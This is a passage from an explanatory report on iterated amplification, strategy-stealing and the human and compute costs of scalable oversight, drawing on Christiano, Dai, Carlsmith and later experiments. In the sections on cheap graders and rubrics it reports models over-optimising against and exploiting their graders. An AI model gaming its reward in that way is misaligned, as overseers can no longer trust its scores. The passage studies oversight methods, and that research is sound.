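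Oversight can also rule out useful plans. Hubinger noted that some of the strategies an AI needs to stay competitive may be hard to justify, even to a well-informed overseer. He suggested that the AI could skip the usual evaluation if it could show that a strategy doesn't favour some values over others, and he offered a preliminary formula for testing this.

### When values are the handicap

Equally capable players can still have unequal chances of winning if one of them cares more about what happens after a defeat. Dai shows this with a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Player A values winning at 3, a win for player B at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. Player B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first, then B, and each can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives that player a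 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing is worth 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Although A has the same button as B and could press it first, A prefers B's victory to a large risk of disaster.

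Taylor's proof doesn't cover this game, because the shares no longer add up to one when both players can lose. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that if people had solved alignment almost completely, the contest would be close enough to unit-sum for those who care mainly about the long run, because they would mostly be dividing a fixed stock of cosmic resources. Dai disagreed, pointing to war, threats of mutual destruction and a wasteful race into space. In his model of the race, two players each own half a galaxy, and each burns half of what it owns competing for a share of a second galaxy. Greenblatt guessed that the real waste would be small, because a tiny fraction of resources could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the highest possible speed.

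Even if Dai is right about the waste, the two players in his space race end up equally rich. The race shrinks the prize without favouring either side, so it is weaker evidence against strategy-stealing than the button game.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew much the same distinction in a 2025 talk. Wasteful contests such as arms races hurt everyone involved, so everyone has a reason to negotiate an end to them. He was more worried about agents whose values are themselves a competitive advantage. His extreme example is a "locust-like" agent that only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even paperclips, would hold back. It couldn't persuade the locust to do the same, because burning resources is what the locust wants. More ordinary values, such as a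 refusal to lie or steal, might also be a handicap.

Carlsmith's argument applies even if alignment puts an AI at no disadvantage, so keeping pace would not guarantee a good future. He conceded that he was free to pick the most troublesome rival, the locusts, from all possible value systems, and they may never exist. The outcome also depends on whether defenders can hold territory in space, which one reader thought was about 80% likely.

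### Stopping a rival instead of matching it

Carlsmith's remedy is to restrict competition, for instance by banning the creation of locust-like agents. He finds this frightening too, because the power to enforce such a ban could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Christiano's earlier post ends with a milder version of the idea, that a large coalition doesn't have to copy what a harmful minority does because it can stop the minority from doing it.

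Another of Taylor's results shows how much a majority can gain by coordinating. In one game, each player names one of 100 options, and only those who named the most popular option share the prize. If a majority privately agrees on an option chosen at random, the other players together can expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they make up nearly half of all players. The game is artificial, but the majority gets far more this way than it could by copying its rivals.

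A majority that can act together may therefore manage with a weaker AI, because taxing a rival or cutting off its computing power is easier than outplanning it. Defence can also involve different work from attack. For example, engineers can prove mathematically that an operating system is free of whole classes of flaws, while an attacker looks for one flaw to exploit. But the defender's work isn't always easier, and preventing a deadly pandemic may be harder than starting one.

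The majority also has to notice the rival in time. A commenter on Christiano's post described a gunfighter who learns only after his opponent has fired that the best strategy is to shoot first. The commenter argued that today's technology favours attackers so heavily that a hidden group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory. Another reader replied that the assumption only requires an equally good strategy to exist, not that anyone copies the rival move by move. That is correct, but the existence of such a strategy is little help to a majority that doesn't know it has a rival.

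The majority also has to agree on what to do. AIs with simple, explicit goals might settle on a compromise and act together, while people with vaguer goals argue about how to share power. Christiano thought people had good enough ways of coordinating, but Dai was less sure. Dai also pointed out that if nobody can make strategy-stealing work, effort would be better spent on getting governments to prevent unaligned AI, or on gaining a large enough lead for one group to prevent it alone.

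Coordination would make a capability gap more tolerable, but only for a while. If people start with 99% of resources and grow them by 50% a year while a rival's double, they are still about ten times as rich as the rival after eight years. If they find the rival and agree to act by then, a somewhat weaker AI could be enough. The longer they wait, the closer their AI must come to matching the rival's.

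## What did the first comparison with ordinary training find?

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues made the first comparison between iterated amplification and ordinary training, using five puzzles. For each puzzle, they trained one neural network by amplification and another on the correct answers. Both methods solved the puzzles, but amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2019), Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller described the 2018 paper as the only one that had implemented the scheme.

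### The five puzzles

Each puzzle has a large set of facts, called the context, and questions about it. In one puzzle the context is a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links, and a question asks how many links it takes to get from one point to another. A program written by the researchers acted as the overseer. It never saw the whole context, but it could look up single facts, and these lookups were always correct. For anything else it had to ask the model.

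| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after *k* steps of a fixed rule? | Take half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from two earlier ones? | Find the two earlier values, then look up what they combine to | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
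| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster of points that contains this one? | Find a point nearer the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |

The table simplifies the shortest-path puzzle. To find the first point on the way, the program asks the model that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. It checks which candidates are neighbours, and if both are, it asks the model for distances and keeps the closer one. The subquestion is no easier than the original question, but the answer improves because the program can check and compare two poor guesses instead of relying on one.

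### Permutation powering by hand

A permutation sends each element of a set to an element of the same set, with no two going to the same place. Suppose a permutation of the numbers 1 to 8 sends 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 8 and 8 back to 1, while 2, 7 and 5 form a separate loop. If you apply it 13 times, where does 1 end up?

The program splits 13 into 6 + 6 + 1. It asks the model where 1 goes after six steps, and the correct reply is 4. It then asks where 4 goes after six steps, and the correct reply is 6. Finally, it looks up one step from 6, which gives the answer, 3. If σ is one step, the rule for an even number of steps is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), and an odd number needs one more σ at the end.

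The model learned its six-step answers in the same way. To work out where 1 goes after six steps, the program found where 1 goes after three steps (to 3) and then where 3 goes after three more (to 4). Three-step questions need no model, because the program can look up three single steps in a row.

Halving a question repeatedly saves no work by itself. The 13-step question becomes two six-step questions, then four three-step questions, and finally 13 lookups, the same number as walking the route. Distillation saves work because once the model can answer six-step questions directly, the 13-step question takes only two calls and one lookup. After the model has learned from those answers, it takes one call. Five levels of this kind (2–3 steps, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) cover every question in the puzzle.

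The model has to practise the lower levels for this to work, so the researchers gave each level the same chance of being picked. If they had drawn the number of steps evenly from 2 to 63, over half the questions would have come from the top level and only about 3% from the bottom one. In all five puzzles, they chose the questions so that every subquestion would also turn up reasonably often in training. For a real task, a developer would have to work out such a mix of questions without knowing in advance which subquestions people will ask.

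### The human predictor

The program was free to run, but a person in its place would be slow and expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *human predictor*, to imitate the overseer. It reads a question and the replies received so far, and predicts which subquestion the overseer would ask next or what final answer it would give. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. The overseer answers a question with the model's help, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
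2. The human predictor trains on these records.
3. The human predictor takes the overseer's place and answers many more questions with the model's help. The system saves each question with its final answer.
4. The model trains on the saved pairs.

In the example above, the human predictor would learn from the whole record, including the two six-step questions, while the model would see only the question about 13 steps and the answer 3. The predictor needs far fewer examples because its job is easier: it has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, but not how to solve them. It still has to keep learning, because the replies it receives change as the model improves. At first, many replies contradict each other, and when they do, the overseer returns a question mark instead of an answer.

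The model also learns from answers that keep changing, since it helps to produce them. To steady the process, the researchers generated answers with a running average of the model over about 1,000 training batches. They also started with contexts of size 8 and raised the size towards 64 whenever the model correctly predicted at least 85% of the amplified system's answers, excluding the question marks. Raising the size therefore required no true answers. The network trained on correct answers also had to progress from small contexts to large ones to learn in a reasonable time.

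### What amplification saved and what it cost

Amplification needed far less outside help than supervised learning. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer, depending on the puzzle, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Even 20 million answers would be roughly 800 to 3,300 times as many. Christiano and colleagues expected real tasks to need many more calls, because predicting a person might take a high-quality language model. But they thought that learning to split a task would usually still take far fewer resources than learning to solve it from examples.

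These savings required more computation. To produce one training answer, the system had to call the model and the human predictor between three and ten times. The model then trained on that answer about ten times before the system discarded it. Producing an answer therefore took about as much computation as learning from it, which roughly doubled the total. If the model had used each answer only once, producing answers would have taken about ten times as much computation as training on them.

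The extra training steps add to this. The paper calls the slowdown modest at worst but gives no single figure for it. If the method needed 20% more steps, it would use 2.4 times the computation of supervised learning in total. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the method matched supervised learning "with only slightly more training steps", which is accurate but leaves out the larger of the two increases in computation.

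The doubled computation didn't make training take longer, because a second machine generated answers while the first trained the model. A developer who can buy more hardware could therefore keep this part of the overhead from delaying training.

The researchers also saved computation by splitting the model into one part that reads the whole context and another that uses the result to answer questions. By the end of training, the model reused each reading for 64 or 128 questions, depending on the puzzle, and could use it for the subquestions too. This made training about ten times faster. It would also help with real tasks if people have many questions about the same long document. But supervised learning can reuse readings in the same way, so the split probably made the experiments practical without narrowing the gap between the methods much.

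Twice the computation is an overhead of 100%, even before counting the extra steps. Christiano's later goal was 10%. The 2018 paper describes only one size of model, so its results can't show whether the percentage overhead would shrink as systems grow.

### Why the graphs seem to disagree with the sample counts

When the paper's abstract appeared on an online forum, one reader asked why the graphs showed the two methods learning at nearly the same rate if supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples and amplification only tens of thousands.

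The two figures count different things. The tens of thousands are calls to the overseer, used to train the human predictor, though two of the five puzzles needed fewer than 10,000. The graphs show the model's accuracy as it trains, and under amplification it trains on a very large number of questions. Each run had 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts, or 5 to 10 million contexts. At 64 or 128 questions per context, that would be at most 320 million to 1.28 billion questions, since the smaller contexts early in training came with fewer questions. If the model used each question-answer pair about ten times, there were at most 32 to 128 million different pairs, which is in the same range as the number of examples that supervised learning needed.

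Amplification replaced nearly all the answers an outside expert would have had to supply with answers that the human predictor and the model produced themselves, but it didn't reduce the amount of data the model learned from. It therefore helps a lot if the expert's time limits training, but not at all if computation does.

### A model that trails its teacher

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of the model and of the amplified system at each of the five levels. The amplified system very quickly gets almost everything right on questions about two or three steps, which it can answer without the model. The model learns these answers a little later. The amplified system can then use the model's answers to solve questions about four to seven steps, and so on up to 63.

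At every level, the model is less accurate than the amplified system, because it is learning to imitate that system. The amplified system is slightly less accurate than the model one level down, because it needs several correct replies to give one correct answer. For example, if the model gets 98% of six-step questions right and its mistakes are independent, both replies needed for the 13-step question will be correct about 96% of the time. So a higher level can't become reliable until the levels below it are. The curves also drop suddenly at intervals, but only because the researchers kept moving the model to larger contexts.

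In a later and much smaller experiment, a model became more reliable than the amplified system that taught it. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports this result from runs of the 2018 system ("SupAmp") in which the overseer sometimes failed. A likely reason is that random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so the model mostly learns the correct answers. This wouldn't help with mistakes the overseer makes consistently. The report's author cautioned that such small runs don't yield many insights.

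### How far the result reaches

A hand-written program played the human, so the experiments did not test whether people can split real questions usefully or how much of their time this would take. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that it was unknown whether a model could learn the messy ways people would split questions. The program never made a mistake in dividing a question or looking something up. OpenAI planned to use real people later, but left them out at first to avoid complications.

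The puzzles were also uniform. Evans and colleagues pointed out that the researchers trained a separate model for each puzzle, and that each model broke a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. The transit planner's model would have to forecast ridership, estimate construction costs and look for risks, three tasks with little in common. Evans and colleagues proposed training a single model on many kinds of decomposition, starting with high-school mathematics, but weren't working on the project.

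Every puzzle also has a direct solution, which OpenAI's researchers pretended not to know. The supervised runs confirmed that a network of this kind could learn each puzzle when given the correct answers. Amplification was therefore tested on tasks the network was known to be able to learn. Nobody knows whether that is true of a question like which transit system a city should build.

The result is hard to apply to today's competition because it compares amplification with supervised learning. Supervised learning was in one respect a demanding baseline, since a correct answer gives a model more information than a reward that only marks its own attempt as right or wrong. An amplified model that nearly keeps up with supervised learning has therefore done well. OpenAI's stated aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it.

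But these experiments did not test the main strength of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which is that a model can find methods nobody showed it. The overseer already had a correct way to solve every puzzle, and both networks had to answer immediately, without the long written reasoning that current models learn to produce. The factor of two applies to replacing correct answers with decompositions on small puzzles. The factor for matching a model that has learned to reason by trial and error could be far higher, and the 2018 experiments put no upper limit on it.

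## How much human judgment does the scheme need, and can it be made affordable?

The program that played the overseer in 2018 cost almost nothing to run, but a developer would have to pay a person to split each question and combine the replies. Suppose the developer needs one million of these decompositions, each takes ten minutes, and the workers earn $100 an hour. That would take about 167,000 hours and cost about $17 million.

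### Paying for a million decompositions

The assumed wage is realistic. AI companies now hire professionals to review a model's work, grade its answers or show how they approach a problem. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports pay of $100 an hour or more. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits such experts, says its average contracted rate is $91 an hour. At that rate, the million decompositions would cost $15.2 million.

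Published averages for hourly pay at Mercor alone range from $86, in a January report by Fortune (2026), to about $125, a figure that Dagens PS's Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* attributes to the company's chief executive, Brendan Foody. Pay varies much more between kinds of work. The same article puts the average for AI trainers in general at $31. Dermatologists can earn up to $250, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 for civil rights attorneys.

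The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's flagship model of 2025, cost $490 million. The table compares the cost of the million decompositions with that figure:

| Who does the work | Hourly pay | Cost of a million decompositions | Share of Grok 4's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $5.2 million | 1% |
| Average Mercor expert | $91 | $15.2 million | 3% |
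| Dermatologist, top rate | $250 | $41.7 million | 9% |
| Civil rights attorney, advertised rate | $400 | $66.7 million | 14% |

These shares would be smaller still if measured against everything a developer spends on computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of the models it released. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than $15.2 million every four hours.

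The developer also has to pay the recruiter. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June, and it pays experts just over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. Clients may therefore pay around a third more than the experts receive.

Christiano later aimed for an overhead of about 10% for the scheme. For a training run that costs as much as Grok 4's, that is $49 million, enough to pay people $91 an hour for about 3.2 million ten-minute decompositions. But the 10% would also have to cover the extra computation.

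### Why the number is uncertain

Ten minutes per decomposition is a reasonable guess for some tasks. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that people generally needed 10 to 15 minutes to summarise one piece of a novel. A planner could need much longer to split up the question of which transit system a city should build. At an hour each, a million decompositions would cost $91 million.

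The number of decompositions a model needs is even harder to estimate. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories, with a stronger model scoring each attempt in place of a human expert. Reaching the best result took on the order of 100,000 scores. If people had given those scores at ten minutes each, this one narrow skill would have cost about $1.5 million. A thousand such skills, learned separately, would cost $1.5 billion, three times as much as training Grok 4. The total would be lower if skill at splitting questions carries over between fields. It probably does to some extent, but nobody knows how far.

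A developer also can't buy all the judgments once and keep reusing them, the way a set of labelled photographs can train one image-recognition model after another. Christiano's *Efficient feedback*, on Arbital, explains that ratings of a model's own answers go out of date because the model gives different answers as it changes, and people have to rate the new ones. The model's inputs can change too. Users may respond to a chatbot's errors with detailed corrections that people rarely give each other, so examples of human conversation don't prepare the model for them.

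Iterated amplification has this problem in a milder form. The overseer's first subquestion depends only on the original question, so a record of it stays useful, but the later subquestions and the final answer depend on the copies' changing replies. For example, an overseer who receives three nonsensical estimates of construction costs has to respond quite differently from one who receives three good estimates that disagree slightly.

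Suitable people may also be scarce. Foody estimates that the laboratories want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply, although he has an interest in saying so. Mercor's contractors do work enough hours in total. At $91 an hour, $4 million a day buys about 44,000 hours, so they could finish the million decompositions in four days if they did nothing else.

People who can still add something to what the model does alone are harder to find. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he is sure no model will solve within two years, then gets the answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour. An overseer has to coordinate several copies of the model better than one copy could by itself, even if the model is better at mathematics. As models learn to split problems in their own reasoning, fewer people will be able to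 do this.

On the other hand, a developer may need less labour once a model has learned a skill. *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that projects in a particular speciality tend to shrink at that point. A speech and language consultant said one model learned so quickly from her corrections that it relied on her less within a few weeks.

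### OpenAI's book summaries

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of decomposition with real people. They trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. A person needed over 12 hours on average to read such a book and more than an hour to summarise it.

A simple algorithm cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The algorithm then joined several summaries together for the model to summarise, and this repeated until one summary covered the whole book. At every level the model also received summaries of earlier parts of the book, which gave it some context.

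People worked on one piece at a time, either writing a summary themselves or choosing the better of two summaries by the model. At the higher levels, each piece consisted of summaries the model had already written, so people could judge a summary of a long stretch of the book without reading that stretch. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the human summaries, then used reinforcement learning, with a second model predicting which summaries people would prefer.

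Each summary or comparison took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a whole book. People produced about 100,000 of them, which would have taken at most as long as 2,000 books, or about 26,000 hours. At today's average pay for AI trainers, 26,000 hours would cost about $800,000.

Comparing summaries took people less time than writing them. A person needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 minutes to summarize it. Comparing two summaries took 1.5 minutes plus reading time, but people usually made three comparisons per passage, so the average was about 1.8 minutes per comparison. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries and, by these timings, needed about 1,400 hours of human work instead of 2,200. With half as much data of each kind, the two methods performed about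 equally well, so comparisons were more useful than additional written summaries only after the model had learned to write decent summaries.

Wu and colleagues also found that people didn't need to work on every part of a book. A model trained only on the opening 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on pieces from all levels. Adding more labels from all levels didn't help, and the last large model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it. They could not explain why. It is encouraging that training on one part of a book transferred to the rest, but every piece of work was a summary, so the task was nearly as uniform as the 2018 puzzles.

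To test the finished models, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one and rate the summaries. The best model received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for more than 15%. On average, its summaries were still much worse than human-written ones.

Part of the trouble came from how the project saved labour. People judged every kind of step, but they checked each summary only against the text it was made from. At the higher levels, that text was the model's own earlier summaries, so people lacked the evidence to catch some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. A person who sees only the summary cannot notice the mistake. People also agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were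 less coherent.

Wu and colleagues would ideally have let people consult the original text when a summary was confusing. They decided against it partly because their models could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, a limit models passed long ago. Consulting the text would also slow each judgment, losing some of the time saved.

In the book-summarisation project, an algorithm decided how to split the books, so the experiment didn't test how long people take to think of useful subquestions. That may be the most time-consuming part of an overseer's work. The researchers also didn't train a model to summarise a whole book in one step, so the experiment covers only the labour of amplification.

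### Asking people less often

The 2018 models learned from tens of millions of questions and answers. Suppose a modern model needs 100 million. If people decomposed every question, at ten minutes each and $91 an hour, the work would cost $1.5 billion. If they decomposed only 1% of the questions, it would cost $15.2 million, the same as in the earlier example. The developer would then need another way to decompose the other 99%, and the results would have to be ones that people would endorse.

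The 2018 design used a human predictor for this, a model that imitates the overseer. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano describes the equivalent for training on approval, in which one model learns to predict people's ratings and another learns from those predictions. He saw an advantage in predicting comparisons instead of scores, because a fixed scale needs constant adjustment as answers get better.

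But training pushes the model towards whatever the predictor rewards, including answers that people would dislike. Ye and Benton saw this within a few hundred training steps. The stand-in expert's scores rose and then fell, while the predictor's kept rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse.

They therefore trained in a loop. The model practises against a cheap grader, the expert writes fresh feedback on the latest answers, and the grader learns from that feedback before training continues. They tried this on short stories, written by the small open model Qwen3-8B, and on plans for experiments in AI alignment, written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The percentages in the table show how much of the improvement from full expert scoring each method achieved:

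| How the cheap grader learned | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert's guidance in its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining on the expert's written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

A tenfold reduction in the number of judgments would cut the cost from $15.2 million to $1.5 million if each judgment took the same time, but each would probably take longer. The retrained graders learned from detailed written assessments, and a grader that learned from the scores alone was much easier to over-optimise against. If an expert needs ten minutes to give a score but half an hour to write an assessment, replacing the scores with a tenth as many assessments reduces the expert's time by only 70%.

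The experts in these experiments were larger Claude models, so the results show how little expert input one model needs to learn another's judgment. People may be harder to predict, especially if several experts disagree. For research plans, the expert and the grader came from the same developer, which may have helped them agree. Still, the expert keeps control of the standard, because the expert's new judgments correct the grader throughout training.

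Christiano's second suggestion was *active learning*, or asking people only about the cases where their answers would teach the system most. Ye and Benton tried two ways of choosing stories. One picked those on which the cheap grader gave inconsistent marks, and the other picked those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither worked better than choosing at random. The test was limited, since they picked only a handful of examples from a pool of about 100 to improve the grader's instructions. Choosing by disagreement also required the expert to judge the whole pool first, so it couldn't have saved expert time in that form.

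The third approach is *semi-supervised learning*, which learns from a small amount of labelled data and a large amount of unlabelled data. In the reinforcement learning version, a model makes many attempts but receives a reward for only a few. It can still use the others to learn what usually happens after each action, which helps it work out what earned the reward. The model still learns the human standard as long as the rewarded attempts resemble the rest. Christiano pointed out that research on this usually assumes all labels are scarce. A developer training on feedback has plenty of ordinary labelled data and lacks only fresh judgments of the current model. Pretraining has probably made this easier since he wrote, because a model already trained on a lot of text needs fewer examples to learn what a person is asking for.

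Hubinger mentions that an even simpler way to save labour is to let the model play the human's part some of the time, either in a fixed share of cases or more often when it is confident. He considers this effectively the same as using a human every time. This is true if the model is right when it is confident. But if it confidently makes a mistake that a person would have caught, the case never reaches a person, and the next model learns the mistake.

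A developer could also send people a random sample of the confident cases. If a mistake affects one decomposition in a thousand, people who check 10,000 will see it about ten times. If it affects one in a million, they have a 99% chance of missing it. Random checks can therefore keep ordinary quality high with little human work, but they offer little protection against rare failures, which may be the most dangerous.

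### Models as judges

Developers of ordinary models have gone further and replaced some human labels completely. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of answers using a short list of written principles. The model's choices replaced human judgments of which answer was less harmful, while people continued to judge which was more helpful. For harmlessness, people mainly write the principles and check the results, so the human work needed hardly grows with the amount of training.

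Rubrics, or lists of criteria for marking an answer, divide the work in a similar way. Fortune describes contractors at Mercor using detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs. An expert can write a rubric once and leave the marking to a model.

It is unclear how much of the expert's judgment a rubric can capture. Ye and Benton had a strong model write rubrics from ten examples of the expert's assessments, and revised them during training. For short stories, rubrics achieved about 35% of the possible improvement, nearly all of it before the first revision. The cheap grader later gave almost every story close to full marks, and new rubrics no longer helped. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the grader's original instructions. Ye and Benton suspect that once a model has learned to exploit a grader, changing the grader's instructions can't correct its judgment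 much.

Current models also seem unready to replace experts in some professions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score Mercor lists, 27.4%, on a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys built with the company Harvey. Judging a legal memo is easier than writing one, so a model may be a better judge than this score suggests. But before relying on a model's verdicts, a developer would need to check them against attorneys' verdicts.

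People paid for their judgment may use AI to produce it. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, and some have been caught doing so, a spokeswoman said, according to the Mint article. A developer who wants human judgment for safety reasons would also have to pay for this kind of supervision.

The AI judgments in iterated amplification trace back, round by round, to questions that a person answered alone, unlike those of a model that grades answers by whatever standards it picked up in pretraining. Frontier developers also can't copy Ye and Benton's arrangement, because they have no stronger model to use as the expert, which is the role the amplified system is supposed to fill.

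Debate before a human judge could in theory require very few human judgments per question. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of a million small steps, each of which a person could check. One model defends the answer and another claims there is a mistake. The defender states the result it had reached halfway. If the critic accepts this result, the mistake must be in the second half; otherwise, it must be in the first. After 20 such halvings, only one step is left for the human to check.

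This costs far less than checking all million steps, but training requires many debates. A million debates with a ten-minute judgment each would again cost $15.2 million, unless a model learns to predict the judge's decisions. Amplification costs about the same per question, because an overseer splits each question only one level deep.

The argument also assumes that the critic can find the mistake, that people would judge the same step the same way each time, and that the mistake lies in a single step. Wu and colleagues describe a case where the last assumption would fail. A novel may build up love or resentment through small details spread over many chapters, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. A person checking each step could then find nothing wrong, even though the summary of the book misses one of its main themes.

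## How much computation and time do the rounds of training add?

A developer could skip the rounds of training and have the overseer and the model copies work through the whole tree of subquestions each time someone asks a question. The computation this takes grows very quickly as the tree gets deeper. If every question leads to *b* subquestions and the tree is *d* levels deep, the bottom level alone needs *b* to the power *d* calls to the model. With three subquestions per question and nine levels, the bottom level needs 19,683 calls, and the whole tree has 29,524 questions.

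With distillation, the number of model calls needed for each training answer does not depend on the depth of the tree. The overseer splits each question once, into three subquestions, and the current model answers them, having learned to answer as a smaller tree would. Suppose each of ten rounds trains on a million questions. The overseer works alone in the first round, and the other nine rounds need 27 million calls. Running the full tree would use that many calls on the first 915 questions. If distillation loses little accuracy, the finished model can then answer each further question in a single call.

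This means the finished model takes little computation to run, but it doesn't show how much computation training takes. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an early explanation of the scheme, called that "a more open question" and had not explored what would have to be true for the scheme to compete with other AI projects. A reader later asked why its supporters wrote so little about efficiency. Another researcher guessed that it could plausibly compete with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward, because human effort might be a small part of what training requires, but found it very hard to predict how it would compare with language models like GPT-2.

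### The cost of a training answer

The extra computation goes mainly into producing the answers that the model learns from. Suppose one answer takes *n* calls, each costing *c*. The model then trains on the answer *r* times, and each training step costs *s*. A developer who already had the correct answers would pay only for the training steps, so the overhead is:

overhead = (*n* × *c*) / (*r* × *s*)

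By this measure, the overhead was about 100% for Christiano and colleagues in 2018. The table shows the overhead for ten calls per answer:

| Times the model trains on each answer | A call costs a third of a training step | A call costs the same as a training step | A call costs five training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333% | 1,000% | 5,000% |
| 2 | 167% | 500% | 2,500% |
| 10 | 33% | 100% | 500% |
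| 100 | 3% | 10% | 50% |

As a rule of thumb, training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. A call that involves about as much text as the training example therefore takes a third as much computation as a training step. But current models often reason at length before they answer, and the distilled model doesn't train on that reasoning, so a call can involve much more text than the training example. If it involves 15 times as much, the call takes as much computation as five training steps.

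Training on each answer more times reduces the overhead, but a model trained on the same answer too many times starts to memorise it. The answers also go out of date as the model that helped produce them improves. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught a small model mathematics from solutions found by search, training on each solution only twice. At that rate, with ten calls per answer, the overhead would be 167% to 2,500%, far above Christiano's goal of 10%.

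These percentages apply only to the training on amplified answers, so the increase in a developer's total computation is smaller. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, copying abilities that a model gained through reinforcement learning takes far less computation than the reinforcement learning did. If training on the amplified answers took 2% of a developer's total computation, an overhead of 500% would add 10% to the total.

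### What many calls cost in practice

Recursive language models resemble an amplified system without the human. Instead of reading a long document directly, the model writes code that cuts the document into pieces and calls a model on each piece. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, measured what this costs when GPT-5 coordinates the work and the smaller GPT-5-mini handles the pieces. The table gives the score out of 100 and the average price per task, for different limits on how many levels deep the calls may go:

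| Task | GPT-5 alone | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a collection of code | 24 for $0.13 | 62 for $0.11 | 66 for $0.15 | 58 for $0.15 |
| Classifying the entries of a long list and combining the results | 44 for $0.14 | 56 for $0.43 | 56.5 for $1.10 | 58 for $0.51 |
| Comparing pairs of entries in a list | 0.1 for $0.16 | 58 for $0.33 | 65.5 for $0.33 | 76 for $0.39 |

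The cost doesn't grow exponentially with depth here, because the model decides how many calls to make and need not use every level. For the classification task, one level cost about three times as much on average as GPT-5 alone and two levels cost eight times as much, but three levels cost less than two. The standard deviation with two levels was $3.25, so a few attempts must have cost far more than the rest. GPT-5 alone scored low on the code questions partly because it sometimes hit its input limit.

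*Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) tested a related system with GPT-5-mini. When one copy of the model has not finished a task, the system passes the work to a fresh copy. The system cost an average of 31.5 cents per task and improved accuracy on all four benchmarks, from 87% to 92% on the easiest and from 14% to 38% on the hardest.

The 100 million training answers assumed in the discussion of human labour would cost $43 million at 43 cents each, or 9% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. At $1.10 each, they would cost $110 million, or 22%. A developer running its own models would pay less than these retail prices, but answers to frontier questions would probably need larger models and longer reasoning, which would raise the cost. Even so, an expert's time costs far more than model calls. Ten minutes at Mercor's average rate costs about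 $15, as much as 35 of the 43-cent answers.

Decomposition is most wasteful when a question doesn't need it. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the work on recursive models, token use and cost rose by orders of magnitude as soon as recursion began. DeepSeek v3.2 could do one of the tasks, finding a single phrase in a long text, by itself in 3.6 seconds. Going from one level of recursion to two sometimes reduced token use, often because the model crashed or got stuck in a loop. An overseer in iterated amplification would have to recognise questions that don't need decomposition and answer them directly.

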